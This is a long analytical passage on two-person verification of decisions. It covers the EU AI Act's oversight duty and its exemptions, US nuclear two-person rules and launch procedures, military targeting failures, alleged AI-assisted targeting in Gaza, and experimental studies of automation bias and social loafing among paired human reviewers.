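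Prüm II is a better test of the exemption. When police search a foreign database with a face from security footage, the person in the footage takes no part. Unless a law lifts two-person verification, a second person should also confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Asking another country for the person's details, which is the step Prüm II regulates, is arguably already an action based on the identification.

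Article 111 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, gives AI components of the EU's large migration, border and justice databases until 31 December 2030 to comply, if they were in service before 2 August 2027. These databases include Eurodac, the Visa Information System and the Schengen Information System, which border guards and police use to look for wanted or missing people. A border authority could therefore use an older component for three years after two-person verification applies to a supermarket, without needing an exemption. EU agencies are meanwhile adopting upgraded face recognition and building tools to profile travellers, according to Statewatch's *Cop out*.

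### Military, defence and national security

Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army, an intelligence service or a private contractor. This removes the duties on logging, accuracy and authorisation as well as the second reviewer required by Article 14(5). The exclusion does not depend on a parliament first finding a requirement disproportionate.

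The exclusion covers only systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army uses face recognition to detect intruders at a barracks, the Act does not apply. If it lends the same system to the city police to look for thieves at a festival, the Act applies to that use, and the police need two people to confirm a match unless a law exempts them.

National security is harder to separate from police work. In Sweden, the statute on live identification covers the Security Police when they process data under the Criminal Data Act, but a different law governs their processing for national security. An officer looking for the same suspect could therefore face different rules depending on how the agency classifies the case.

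Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* reports that civil society groups fear governments will use the exclusion for ordinary border management, and notes that member states have no common definition of national security. It also argues that the exclusion conflicts with the case law of the Court of Justice, which distinguishes between what a state does itself and activities that involve private parties. If that argument is right, a company that runs face recognition for a security service might still be partly subject to EU law. Until a court decides, any requirement for a second person in this area must come from national law or the armed forces' orders.

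### Is the exemption in the wrong place?

A broadcaster needs two people to confirm a politician's name in an archive clip, while a police force with an exemption could arrest someone after one person had checked the match, though the ban on relying solely on the output would still apply. A false match can lead to a night in a cell or worse, and police have already made wrongful arrests after false matches. *Recital 73* justifies two-person verification by the "significant consequences" of an incorrect match, yet it allows lawmakers to remove the requirement in the fields where those consequences are usually most serious.

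The objection is especially strong for asylum and border control. A shopper whom a guard wrongly turns away can complain in their own language and shop elsewhere, but an asylum seeker whom a system confuses with someone else may have to contest the match from a detention centre, through an interpreter, before a deadline. Ibsais (2025) argues that the Act's exemptions for border control risk worsening discrimination against refugees and asylum seekers. *The AI Act isn't enough*, by the digital rights network EDRi, calls the Act's protections for high-risk systems dangerously weak, with police and migration uses among its main concerns.

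Defenders of the exemption can argue that some cases are too urgent to wait for a second person. The Swedish government argues that face recognition can do in seconds what would otherwise take days or weeks, and that this speed can be decisive in preventing a planned crime or finding a fugitive. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second is 84 metres away after a minute, which may be too far in a busy station. If the system has just recognised someone who is about to attack a crowd, people could die while an officer waits for a colleague to return to their desk.

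However, this argument applies to only a small share of searches. A detective who runs a picture through a database a week after a burglary can usually wait for a colleague. Even live searches often involve two people, such as an operator in a control room and an officer in the street. The recital lets the operator count as one of the two, so the officer could be the other if they had the necessary training and actually compared the faces before acting.

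Staffing is a more general difficulty. Keeping one extra reviewer on duty around the clock takes almost five people working 35 hours a week each, before holidays and illness, and a small border post may not have them. The reviewing itself can take little time. If a camera produces about sixty alerts a day and each second check takes a minute, the extra work is one hour a day. Since the two people may belong to different organisations, several posts could share a remote reviewer. The cost would then depend mainly on having someone available when an alert comes in, and a regional night desk could provide that more cheaply than a second officer at every post.

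The other safeguards partly support the reply, because police answer to prosecutors and courts in a way that a supermarket does not. A judge may refuse to keep a suspect in custody if a face match is the only evidence. But a judge usually sees the case after the arrest, and whoever authorises the search beforehand cannot know whom the system will mistake for the suspect. If courts adopt the strict reading of "solely", police would need separate evidence before an arrest, and that requirement would be a better substitute for the second reviewer than these safeguards are.

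These replies support an exemption for live alerts about serious and immediate danger when no second reviewer is available. They give much less support for exempting archive searches or asylum refusals, where a mistake can do lasting harm and a few minutes' delay rarely matters. Article 14(5) allows lawmakers to create either exemption, subject to the Charter.

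## How do military two-person rules work?

The AI Act leaves purely military systems to the armed forces' own rules. The best documented of these are the American rules for nuclear weapons, which cover much more than launches. Mechanics repairing a missile, guards at a silo with a broken alarm and staff handling launch codes must all work in pairs.

### From bank vaults to missiles

Two-person rules began in finance, where firms used them to protect valuables and limit their liability, according to *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written for Sandia National Laboratories, which helps to design US nuclear weapons.

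Pedersen opens with two robberies that defeated a two-person rule. In 1983 six armed men entered a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport. Two guards held the keys to the vault, and each knew only part of the combination. An employee had told the robbers who the two guards were, and the robbers poured a flammable liquid over both and threatened them until they gave in. In Belfast in 2004, gangs threatened the families of two Northern Bank officials, who then let the robbers into the vault, where they took £26.5 million. In both cases the second keyholder added little protection because the robbers could threaten both.

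Nuclear weapons raised the same worry about a lone insider. In 1958 Fred Iklé and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US defence research institute, studied how a weapon might go off by accident or because of one disturbed or disloyal serviceman. Working in pairs became standard in the US nuclear forces over the following years.

### The American definition

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. Both must be able to detect "incorrect or unauthorized procedures" in the task and must understand its safety and security requirements.

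In the American rule, "unauthorized" covers sabotage and theft, and "incorrect" covers honest mistakes, so the rule is partly meant to catch errors. If a mechanic starts to connect the wrong cable, the colleague beside him must know enough to recognise the mistake. A guard with no technical training therefore cannot serve as the second person.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) defines a "no-lone zone" as an area where nobody may be alone. Team members must act at once to stop a wrong or unauthorised act, and must report it. A violation occurs when a lone person in the zone has had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon or critical component, even if they did nothing. Briefly losing sight of a colleague is therefore acceptable if the colleague had no chance to do harm. When more than two people are working, one may use a lavatory inside the zone if it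 gives no access to the weapon.

The Air Force now states a more modest aim for its two-person rule. Wellerstein and Kelly (2018), in *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*, quote the 2013 version, which aimed "to make sure" that a lone individual could not perform a wrong or unauthorised act. The current version aims to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act.

Militaries enforce the rule through buildings and equipment as well as through orders (Wellerstein, 2018, *Two-man rule*). The best-known example is a pair of launch keys too far apart for one person to turn both at once. A more ordinary example is a storeroom door with two locks, where the U.S. Air Force makes sure that no individual can open both.

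One of the strictest checks in the rules applies to tests in which the U.S. Air Force sends simulated launch commands to equipment in a missile silo. Before such a test, the Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) require a "last-look inspection" by two people who were not on the team that prepared the silo. They must physically verify, among other things, that the first team disconnected and capped the ignition cable, inserted the safety pins and removed the battery from the guidance system. The inspectors are more independent than two people who do a job side by side, because they check other people's work and look at the equipment itself instead of the paperwork.

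### Vetting and exceptions

A pair offers little protection if both members are dishonest or unwell, so the armed forces vet everyone who works with nuclear weapons. They do this mainly through the Personnel Reliability Program, part of a wider scheme called the Personnel Reliability Assurance Program. According to the U.S. Air Force doctrine publication *Nuclear Surety* (2020), the scheme qualifies and certifies people at the start, then monitors them throughout their assignment. Commanders look for integrity, reliability, trustworthiness and loyalty to the United States.

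The rules restrict who can form a team, to allow for gaps in the vetting. Two people who have only interim certification may not be paired. People with clearance for Sigma 14, a category of secrets about ways to set off a weapon without authorisation, may not join a team with possible access to a weapon, because they would need less help than most to misuse it.

Personnel may break the two-person rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security, though a war exercise does not count as one. Even then, US forces may not use a nuclear weapon without a valid, authenticated order, or hand one to an ally's forces without an order permitting the transfer. The rules also allow a pilot to fly a single-seat aircraft with nuclear weapons on board, as long as his certification is not interim.

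Even in a missile launch centre, one of the two officers on duty may sleep. Both must be awake if the container with the authentication codes is unlocked, the blast door is unsecured or, with narrow exceptions, they have a visitor. The Air Force presumably lets one officer sleep the rest of the time because the other cannot do much while the codes are locked away and crews in other centres are monitoring the same missiles.

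### A launch order, step by step

The Minuteman III is the United States' land-based intercontinental missile. Each squadron has 50 missiles in underground silos and five launch centres, each with two officers on duty. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how an order would reach the officers.

The president first chooses a strike option and reads out a code from a plastic card known as the "biscuit". The code proves his identity to the command centre, normally the one in the Pentagon, but unlocks nothing. Officers there turn the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the number of the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the missiles. They can send it within about a minute.

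An alarm sounds in the launch centre and the message arrives. The two officers open a locked safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message. If the codes match, the order is authentic. The U.S. Air Force requires both officers to authenticate the order before either starts a launch command.

The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, an account from a launch centre that is now a museum, describes a small red safe above the deputy commander's console with two launch keys inside. Each officer had a padlock on the safe and knew only the combination to their own padlock, so neither could reach the keys alone. The commander called out the codes as the deputy repeated them, and then they turned their keys in unison. The switches were 12 feet (about 3.7 metres) apart. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* gives the same distance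 for the Minuteman II, an older model, and puts the whole sequence at under five minutes.

Turning both keys counts as one vote to launch, and a prompt launch requires a second vote from another launch centre or from an airborne command post. Missiles could leave their silos two minutes after the order arrived, according to Knight-Boyle, and nobody could then recall or disarm them.

The voting system limits the effect of refusals. Two votes out of five are enough, so a launch would still go ahead if three whole crews, or six officers, refused. Refusals spread across more crews would have a greater effect. Since each vote needs both members of a crew, one officer in each of four crews could hold the squadron to a single vote.

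The U.S. Air Force sets a timer of at least 30 minutes on a single vote so that other launch centres have time to notice the command and cancel it. This implies that the missiles would eventually launch if nobody cancelled the command. At least two centres must normally be able to monitor and block every silo in the squadron, and crews must start blocking as soon as they see an unauthorised command. Two officers who conspired could therefore cast a vote, and preventing a launch would then depend on other crews noticing it and responding.

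### Authentic does not mean wise

The two officers confirm that the launch order came from the president. They don't see the intelligence behind it and have no role in deciding whether the order is right. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him.

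According to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises the US Congress, a US president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Members of the armed forces must obey legal orders from a competent authority. They could refuse a plainly illegal order, but CRS expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal.

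More people have to take part further down the chain, where they have less to decide:

| Stage | Who must act | What they confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to use the weapons | The president alone | No confirmation required |
| Sending the order | Officers at the command centre | That the caller is the president |
| Prompt launch from silos | Two officers in each of at least two launch centres | That the order is authentic |
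| Launch from a submarine | Reportedly four officers | That the order is authentic |

This arrangement grew out of worries about the military, not about presidents. In 1948 the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security policy, adopted the principle that the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. In the 1950s President Eisenhower feared that a Soviet attack might cut him off from his forces, so he authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies. In 1961 an adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate commander who could not reach him might start a nuclear war. Later presidents gradually withdrew these powers, and Knight-Boyle dates the last formal one to 1992. Two-person rules, sealed codes and locks on the weapons are all meant to stop anyone below the president from acting without him.

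The main argument for letting the president order a nuclear launch alone is speed. Missiles from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Getting a second person's approval could use up that time, or that person might be dead. The argument is much weaker if the United States would be using nuclear weapons first, since no missiles would be on their way. Members of Congress introduced several bills in 2025 to restrict first use. Knight-Boyle cites a poll in which 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority.

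Britain relies on the two-person rule even more heavily at the lower level. The prime minister alone authorises a launch, but British Trident submarines do not need a code from shore to unlock their missiles, so the crew could physically fire them without an order. The need for several people to cooperate prevents this. Officers authenticate the signal together, the captain gives permission with a key, and the weapon engineer officer pulls a separate trigger.

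### Three episodes

The most famous case of a second person preventing disaster occurred aboard the Soviet submarine B-59. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy dropped practice depth charges to force the submarine to surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, believed war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. Savitsky then talked to the political officer and to Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who happened to be aboard. The submarine surfaced without firing.

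Popular versions of the story add that firing required all three men's consent and that only Arkhipov refused. The evidence for this is thin. Orlov told his story decades later, and other veterans of the mission disagreed with him about what the captain ordered and the rules for using the torpedo. If Orlov was broadly right, Arkhipov helped because he questioned whether an attack made sense and had the standing to tell the captain so, whereas a Minuteman crew is not tasked with judging whether a launch makes sense.

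The rules failed more plainly at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota. On 29 August 2007, airmen loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber bound for Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. All twelve should have carried dummy warheads, but six had nuclear ones. The bomber stood on the airfield overnight and flew to Louisiana the next day, where a ground crew eventually noticed the nuclear warheads. For about 36 hours, the Air Force did not know that six of its nuclear warheads were missing.

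Minot had enough people for a second check. One team took the missiles out of storage, others towed and loaded them, and each should have checked the warheads. The Air Force's investigation found that they skipped the checks or did them badly. A member of the bomber's crew inspected only the missiles under one wing, and those had dummy warheads. Each group relied on the one before it, so none caught the first mistake. Because everyone thought the missiles were harmless, nobody applied the two-person rule or guarded the parked bomber as nuclear weapons require.

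The third episode concerns competence. In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency tests. Investigators eventually implicated about 90 officers, nearly half of the launch officers at the base. The pass mark was 90%, but many officers believed they needed perfect scores for promotion. The Air Force removed nine officers from leadership posts and maintained that the missiles were safe throughout.

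The cheating deprived the Air Force of its evidence that the crews were competent, and the two-person rule requires each officer to be able to spot the other's errors. It does not show that the crews were incompetent, since no wrong launch or accident followed. The cheating also revealed how reluctant officers were to report one another. A few months earlier, the Associated Press had reported that the Air Force had twice in 2013 caught launch officers leaving the blast door open while a colleague slept. In each case, the officer who was awake had helped to break the rule instead of upholding it.

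### Can more people make a weapon less safe?

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which is mainly about guarding nuclear sites, Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argues that adding people or safeguards can backfire in three ways.

The first mechanism is that an extra guard may be the threat. Suppose that one guard in a thousand is disloyal and that any disloyal guard could steal nuclear material alone. With five guards, the chance that at least one is disloyal is about 0.5%. With fifty, it is about 4.9% (1 − 0.999^50). These rates are invented, but they show why a larger force is not necessarily safer. The second mechanism is social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. A guard who knows that a colleague is also watching the fence may watch it less closely. The third is overconfidence. Managers who trust their safeguards may take risks they would otherwise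 avoid. Minot, for example, stored nuclear missiles alongside missiles with dummy warheads, which made a mix-up possible.

The two-person rule addresses the first problem well. If a theft requires two particular guards and one guard in a thousand is disloyal, the chance that both are is one in a million, provided their loyalties are unrelated. This protection fails if someone recruits or threatens both guards, as the Brink's-Mat robbers did. American rules seem to reflect Sagan's worry too, because the Department of Defense requires the number of people in any nuclear operation to be as low as the work allows.

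The other two problems are harder to answer because they affect checking more than consent. A lazy second keyholder still blocks a thief, but a lazy second inspector lets a mistake through. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers who study what they call high-reliability organisations offer a partial answer. On aircraft carriers and in air traffic control, they found crews who watched one another's work closely and spoke up regardless of rank. On this view, overlapping checks work if the organisation trains people to use them and does not punish them for raising an alarm.

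The historical record does not settle the dispute. No country is known to have launched a nuclear weapon without authorisation, which favours the rules. But such a launch would be so rare that even several decades without one are weak evidence about how close one came, and at Minot several layers of people all missed the same error. Experiments on pairs of checkers, which the next section describes, give more direct evidence about loafing.

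### Artillery: calculating twice

Conventional forces also use a second person, and artillery comes closest to using that person purely as a check. A gun crew often cannot see its target, so an observer reports the target's position and soldiers in a fire direction centre work out where to point the gun. A small error can put a shell on their own troops or on a village.

Under the US Army's procedure for manual gunnery, two soldiers plot the target on separate charts and compare their results. Their ranges must agree within 30 metres and their directions within 3 mils. A mil is 1/6,400 of a circle, so 3 mils is about 29 metres at a distance of 10 kilometres. If the results differ by more, the soldiers have to find the mistake before they send the data to the guns. Crews now mostly use computers, but they still check the results by a second means where they can, and the section chief checks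 the settings on the gun.

The strengths of this check are that the second soldier calculates an answer instead of approving someone else's, and that the procedure sets in advance how far the two answers may differ. It cannot catch an error in the information both soldiers receive. If the observer reports the wrong position, the shell will go to the wrong place even if both calculations are correct.

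On 5 December 2001, a US air controller in Afghanistan replaced the battery in his satellite positioning device before passing a target's coordinates to a B-52. When the device restarted, it displayed its own position, and he sent that instead. The bomb killed three American soldiers and several of their Afghan allies. The bomber's crew could not have found the mistake by rechecking the numbers, because the numbers were valid coordinates for the device's position.

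### Dual key in Bosnia

From 1993, NATO could carry out air strikes in Bosnia only with the agreement of both its own commander and the United Nations, which had peacekeepers on the ground. A civilian official gave the UN's approval, usually Yasushi Akashi, the Secretary-General's special representative.

This was dual authorization between institutions with different interests. NATO, and the United States in particular, wanted to be able to punish attacks on the "safe areas" that the UN had declared. The UN feared that air strikes would make it a party to the war and expose its lightly armed troops to revenge. After NATO strikes in May 1995, Bosnian Serb forces did take hundreds of peacekeepers hostage.

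The dual key was one reason Srebrenica fell in July 1995. As Bosnian Serb forces advanced on the town, its Dutch peacekeepers asked several times for air support. UN officers turned down or delayed the requests, and when aircraft finally attacked on 11 July, they hit little and came too late. The Serb forces took the town that day and went on to murder about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys. The peacekeepers were also few and poorly supplied, and UN commanders had been reluctant to use force in any case. But each layer of approval gave reluctant commanders another chance to refuse or delay air support.

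Governments then simplified the procedure. Later that month the UN Secretary-General passed the UN's key from civilians to his military commanders. After a shell killed dozens of people at a market in Sarajevo on 28 August, General Rupert Smith turned the UN key, and NATO began a large air campaign two days later. There were still two keys, but soldiers now held both and largely agreed about what to do.

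"Dual key" also describes the US nuclear bombs in Europe that allied aircraft would carry. The Department of Defense keeps them in American custody until a valid order has arrived through both US and NATO channels, an arrangement that also provides for consent rather than checking.

### Approval chains for air strikes

Most modern air strikes involve many people but no fixed pair. In US practice, analysts nominate a target, others estimate the likely harm to civilians, and lawyers advise. A commander then approves the strike, but a higher-ranking one must do so if the expected harm exceeds a set level. In close air support, a controller near the fighting guides the aircraft, and the pilot reads the target's location and elevation back to the controller. The controller can then correct any numbers the pilot misheard, but the read-back does not show whether the target itself is wrong.

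Each person in the chain answers a different question, so a chain with many people may still include few checks of the target's identity. On 3 October 2015 a US AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had been looking for a building held by the Taliban. When their coordinates led them to an open field, they chose a nearby building that seemed to match the description.

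According to the US military's investigation, the crew sent the building's coordinates to their headquarters about a minute before firing. The headquarters had a list of protected sites that included the hospital, but nobody there realised that the coordinates matched the hospital's. This second group had the information that would have stopped the attack, but they had neither enough time nor a clear duty to check the coordinates against the list.

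### What the rules for autonomous weapons require

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The main US policy on these weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not state how many people must approve an attack, and for some uses the appropriate level may not require anyone to approve individual targets.

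The directive does require several senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the forces receive them. These officials include the department's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They judge a type of weapon months or years before anyone uses it, so they cannot catch a mistake about a particular truck or person.

A group of government experts in Geneva has been negotiating a "rolling text" on autonomous weapons under a UN arms treaty. The 2025 versions similarly do not require two people, or any other number. They call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and list ways to achieve it, such as limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of an operation. A ship's defences have only seconds to react to incoming missiles, so a rule requiring a fixed number of people would be hard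 to apply. That difficulty does not arise when officers compile a list of people to attack over days or weeks.

### Human review of AI-generated targets

Many armed forces now use AI to suggest targets and leave the decision to people. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and that people checked the system's output at every step. Such statements confirm that people review the output, but not how many do so, what they see or how often they reject a suggestion.

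The most detailed allegations concern Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender, which rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said that at its peak it had marked about 37,000 people as suspects. The officers also said the army had checked a sample, found the system right about 90% of the time, and then approved it for wide use early in the war.

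One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that pace, one person could review all 37,000 names in a little over 200 hours. An error rate of 10% would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, though the army did not attack everyone on the list.

Checking only for a man's name or voice catches one kind of mistake, the selection of a woman, because the armed groups have few or no women in their fighting ranks. It would not show that a man was a civil defence worker or that he shared a name with a militant. A second officer who spent another 20 seconds on the same check would hardly have improved the result. The two officers would have needed different evidence, or at least enough time to examine what the system had relied on.

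The Israel Defense Forces rejected this account. They denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist, and described the tool as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence. They also said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the requirements of international law and Israeli orders.

The public evidence cannot settle the dispute. The officers' accounts agree on important points, but they are anonymous and may not represent every unit or the whole war. The military's statement describes what analysts are supposed to do, and officers under pressure could have done much less. Records of how long each review took and how often reviewers rejected a name would help, but Israel has not published any. Its statement also does not specify how many analysts must examine a target or how long they must spend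 on it.

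## Does a second checker catch a machine's mistakes?

A second reviewer stops a false match only by rejecting one that the first has confirmed. How often this happens depends on how accurate each reviewer is and how often the same pictures mislead both. It also depends on whether people check less carefully when they know a colleague is checking too, a question researchers have studied in simulators and hospitals.

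### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms a false match with probability m. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both confirm it is m × m, or m². If the same matches tend to fool both reviewers, the chance is higher:

m² + r·m(1 − m)

Here r is the correlation between the two reviewers' mistakes. It is 0 if one reviewer's mistake gives no clue about the other's, and 1 if they always make the same mistakes. By the same formula, the second reviewer stops a share (1 − r)(1 − m) of the false matches that the first confirms, and this share falls to zero as r approaches 1.

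Requiring two confirmations also loses some true matches. In the table, each reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and wrongly rejects 15% of true ones. These rates are assumed for illustration, not measured.

| Correlation between mistakes | False matches that both confirm | True matches lost |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer only | 30% | 15% |
| r = 0 | 9% | 28% |
| r = 0.5 | 19.5% | 21% |
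| r = 1 | 30% | 15% |

Two reviewers who always agree get the same results as one and cost twice as much. As their judgments become more independent, they stop more false matches but also reject more true ones.

The camera described earlier produced fifty false alerts and nine correct ones in a day. At these reviewer error rates, a single reviewer would confirm fifteen of the false alerts and seven or eight of the correct ones. Two independent reviewers would both confirm four or five of the false alerts and six or seven of the correct ones. Adding the second reviewer would spare about ten innocent people a day but miss roughly one more wanted person.

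Two reviewers can make the same mistakes without ever talking to each other, because some false matches are hard for everyone. Suppose half of the false matches show people who look only vaguely alike, and each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of these. The other half show close lookalikes, and each reviewer wrongly confirms 50% of those. Each reviewer then confirms 30% of false matches overall, but both confirm the same false match in 13% of cases, rather than the 9% expected if their errors were independent. Hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second cannot remove this part of the correlation between their errors.

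The calculation so far assumes that reviewers are as careful when they share the job as when they work alone. If sharing raises the proportion of false matches each reviewer confirms from 30% to 42%, and their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, the pair does no better than one reviewer working alone.

### Pairs in a flight simulator

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier and others, describes a well-known test of whether pairs resist automation bias. It first shows that the bias occurs in a simple flight simulator. Eighty students flew the simulator, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid still improved students' performance overall, because it was usually right.

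In the next experiment, 144 students worked as 48 pairs and 48 solo crews. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and had to press buttons when the aircraft passed certain points on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. The researchers told them that the map and gauges were always right but that the aid sometimes made mistakes. The aid failed to announce six events, so each crew could make up to six omission errors. It also gave six wrong instructions, such as reporting a gauge in the red zone when it was not, so each crew could make up to six commission errors.

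In each pair, the pilot flew and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot watched for events and worked through a sheet of two-digit multiplications, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

Crews made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors. The students thus followed more than half of the wrong instructions, although the correct information was on their screen. A second person made no significant difference to either type of error.

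The researchers also varied the training. One group received the normal training, which said that they could verify the aid's instructions. A second group was told that they must verify them. A third was told to verify everything and was also taught about both kinds of error and the tendency to rely too heavily on automation. The third group made 2.59 commission errors on average, compared with 3.31 in the second group and 3.84 in the first. Training did not affect omission errors. Showing half of the crews the word "Verify" next to every instruction made no difference either.

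Explaining automation bias to the students reduced commission errors by about a third, though they still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. An order to verify had no clear effect. These results modestly support the AI Act's duty to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, if the duty leads to proper training.

An experiment of this size could have missed a small benefit from the second person, but it should have detected the benefit of independent checks. If each person follows 54% of wrong instructions and either can stop a mistake, independent pairs would follow only about 29%, or 1.8 out of six instead of 3.25. The student pairs evidently followed far more than that.

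However, the experiment is an imperfect test of two-person verification. The two students looked at the same display, only one of them responded, and nobody asked the co-pilot for a separate judgement. A co-pilot who noticed a mistake had to speak up before the pilot pressed the button. The researchers didn't measure how closely each student watched the instruments, so the pairs may have failed because the co-pilots were busy with their sums, because they kept quiet, or because both students relied on each other. Under Article 14(5), a second reviewer has to give an answer, so they at least can't keep quiet.

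*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the published version of the crew experiment, connects automation bias to a general human tendency to avoid mental effort. On that view, adding a second person gives people another way to save effort, since trusting a colleague is as easy as trusting a machine.

A parallel study at NASA's Ames Research Center tested professional pilots in a more realistic simulator and found that automation bias persisted in two-person crews. The study had no comparable group of pilots flying alone, as Skitka points out, so it does not show whether crews make fewer of these errors than individuals. After the system falsely reported an engine fire, some crew members remembered other signs of a fire that the simulator had never displayed, as single pilots had in earlier studies. If face reviewers have similar false memories, asking them afterwards why they confirmed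 a match will not reliably reveal what they saw.

### Less effort when the task is shared

Psychologists had reasons to expect pairs might do better or worse than one person. People often do simple, familiar tasks better in the presence of others. But they are prone to social loafing, or making less effort in a group, which Sagan feared among guards at nuclear sites. In an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski that Skitka cites, people in groups of three thought of 75% as many uses for an object as they did alone. They also made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes.

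People can loaf without bad intentions. They work less hard when nobody can tell who did what, or when they expect a capable colleague to do the job anyway. Both conditions are common in double-checking. One diligent person can usually verify a result completely, so a reviewer may reasonably think their own effort makes little difference.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested this directly in a 2016 conference paper, *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*. Thirty-six people, nearly all of them students, ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. An automated system diagnosed the state of one reaction chamber after another, for example "temperature high", and proposed what to do. To check a diagnosis, a participant had to click on two instruments and read the raw data. Half the participants believed they alone were responsible for these checks. The others worked next to a partner on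 the same diagnoses, and the researchers told them only the team's result would count.

People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while people with a partner each fully checked an average of only 85. Together, the two partners checked 125 different diagnoses, which was not significantly more than one person alone. If both partners had checked as many as the solo participants did, and their lapses were unrelated, a pair would have checked about 137. The study was too small to rule out a modest advantage for pairs, but a large part of the expected gain was clearly missing.

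The difference also grew during the session, as solo participants began to check slightly more and those with a partner slightly less. Yet the two groups rated their own motivation and performance similarly. A deployer may therefore learn very little by asking its reviewers whether they are being careful.

Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) adds a possible remedy, which is to tell people they will get feedback on their own performance. In two experiments, people again monitored an automated system either alone or with a partner. Some of those with a partner expected individual feedback afterwards, while others expected only the team to be evaluated. Those who expected only a team evaluation made fewer checks and found 25% fewer of the automation's failures than people working alone. Even their combined result was no better than that of one person.

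Team members who expected individual feedback did about as well as people working alone, and their teams found more failures than individuals did. How much less each person finds when working with a partner can decide whether a second person is worth paying for. Suppose a person working alone finds 80% of failures, and two partners' lapses are unrelated. If each partner finds 25% fewer, or 60%, the pair finds 84%, which is hardly better than one person alone. If each still finds 80%, the pair finds 96%.

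The remedy fits older evidence. In the error-checking experiment reported in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, people who felt more accountable spent longer on the task and worked more accurately. The arrangement of the checks could clarify or obscure individual responsibility. This matters for face matches because the Act requires a log of who verified each result. A name in a log creates some accountability, but it helps less if reviewers never learn whether they were right, or if a supervisor opens the log only after a wrongful arrest.

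### Checking after someone else

In the experiments above, the partners worked at the same time. Face reviewers will often work in sequence, with the operator confirming the match before a colleague looks at it. *Lean back or lean in* (2023) summarises a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey on this arrangement. Two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other, and the second could see how well the first was doing. When the first made almost no mistakes, the second gradually checked less often, and so missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole check alone.

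A good first reviewer can make the second one worse, because a second reviewer who has seen an operator be right two hundred times has good reason to expect the next answer to be right too. This is awkward for two-person verification, since deployers will try to hire good operators. Hiding the operator's answer would prevent the second reviewer from copying it, but they might still assume that a reliable colleague had already caught any mistake.

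*Lean back or lean in* replaced the first person with a robot. The final sample of 42 students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked components and soldering faults. Half of them received boards on which a robot had supposedly marked the defects already, though the researchers had added the marks themselves. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, but then five defects went unmarked.

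Students who worked after the robot found 3.3 of these five defects on average, while students who worked alone found 4.2. The pictures were blurred except for a small square that moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a student uncovered and for how long. The two groups didn't differ significantly on either measure, and both uncovered nearly all of every board. The researchers suspect that the students who followed the robot kept searching as usual but thought less about what they were looking at.

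The result is statistically fragile. The reported p-value of 0.029 is consistent with a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give a value slightly above the usual limit of 0.05. The experiment also concerned omission errors, whereas a face reviewer is mainly at risk of commission errors. If the result holds, it weakens the case for enforcing Article 14(5) by timing each review. Timing would expose a reviewer who clicks "confirm" after a second, but not one who looks at two faces for twenty seconds without really comparing them.

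### Double-checking medicines

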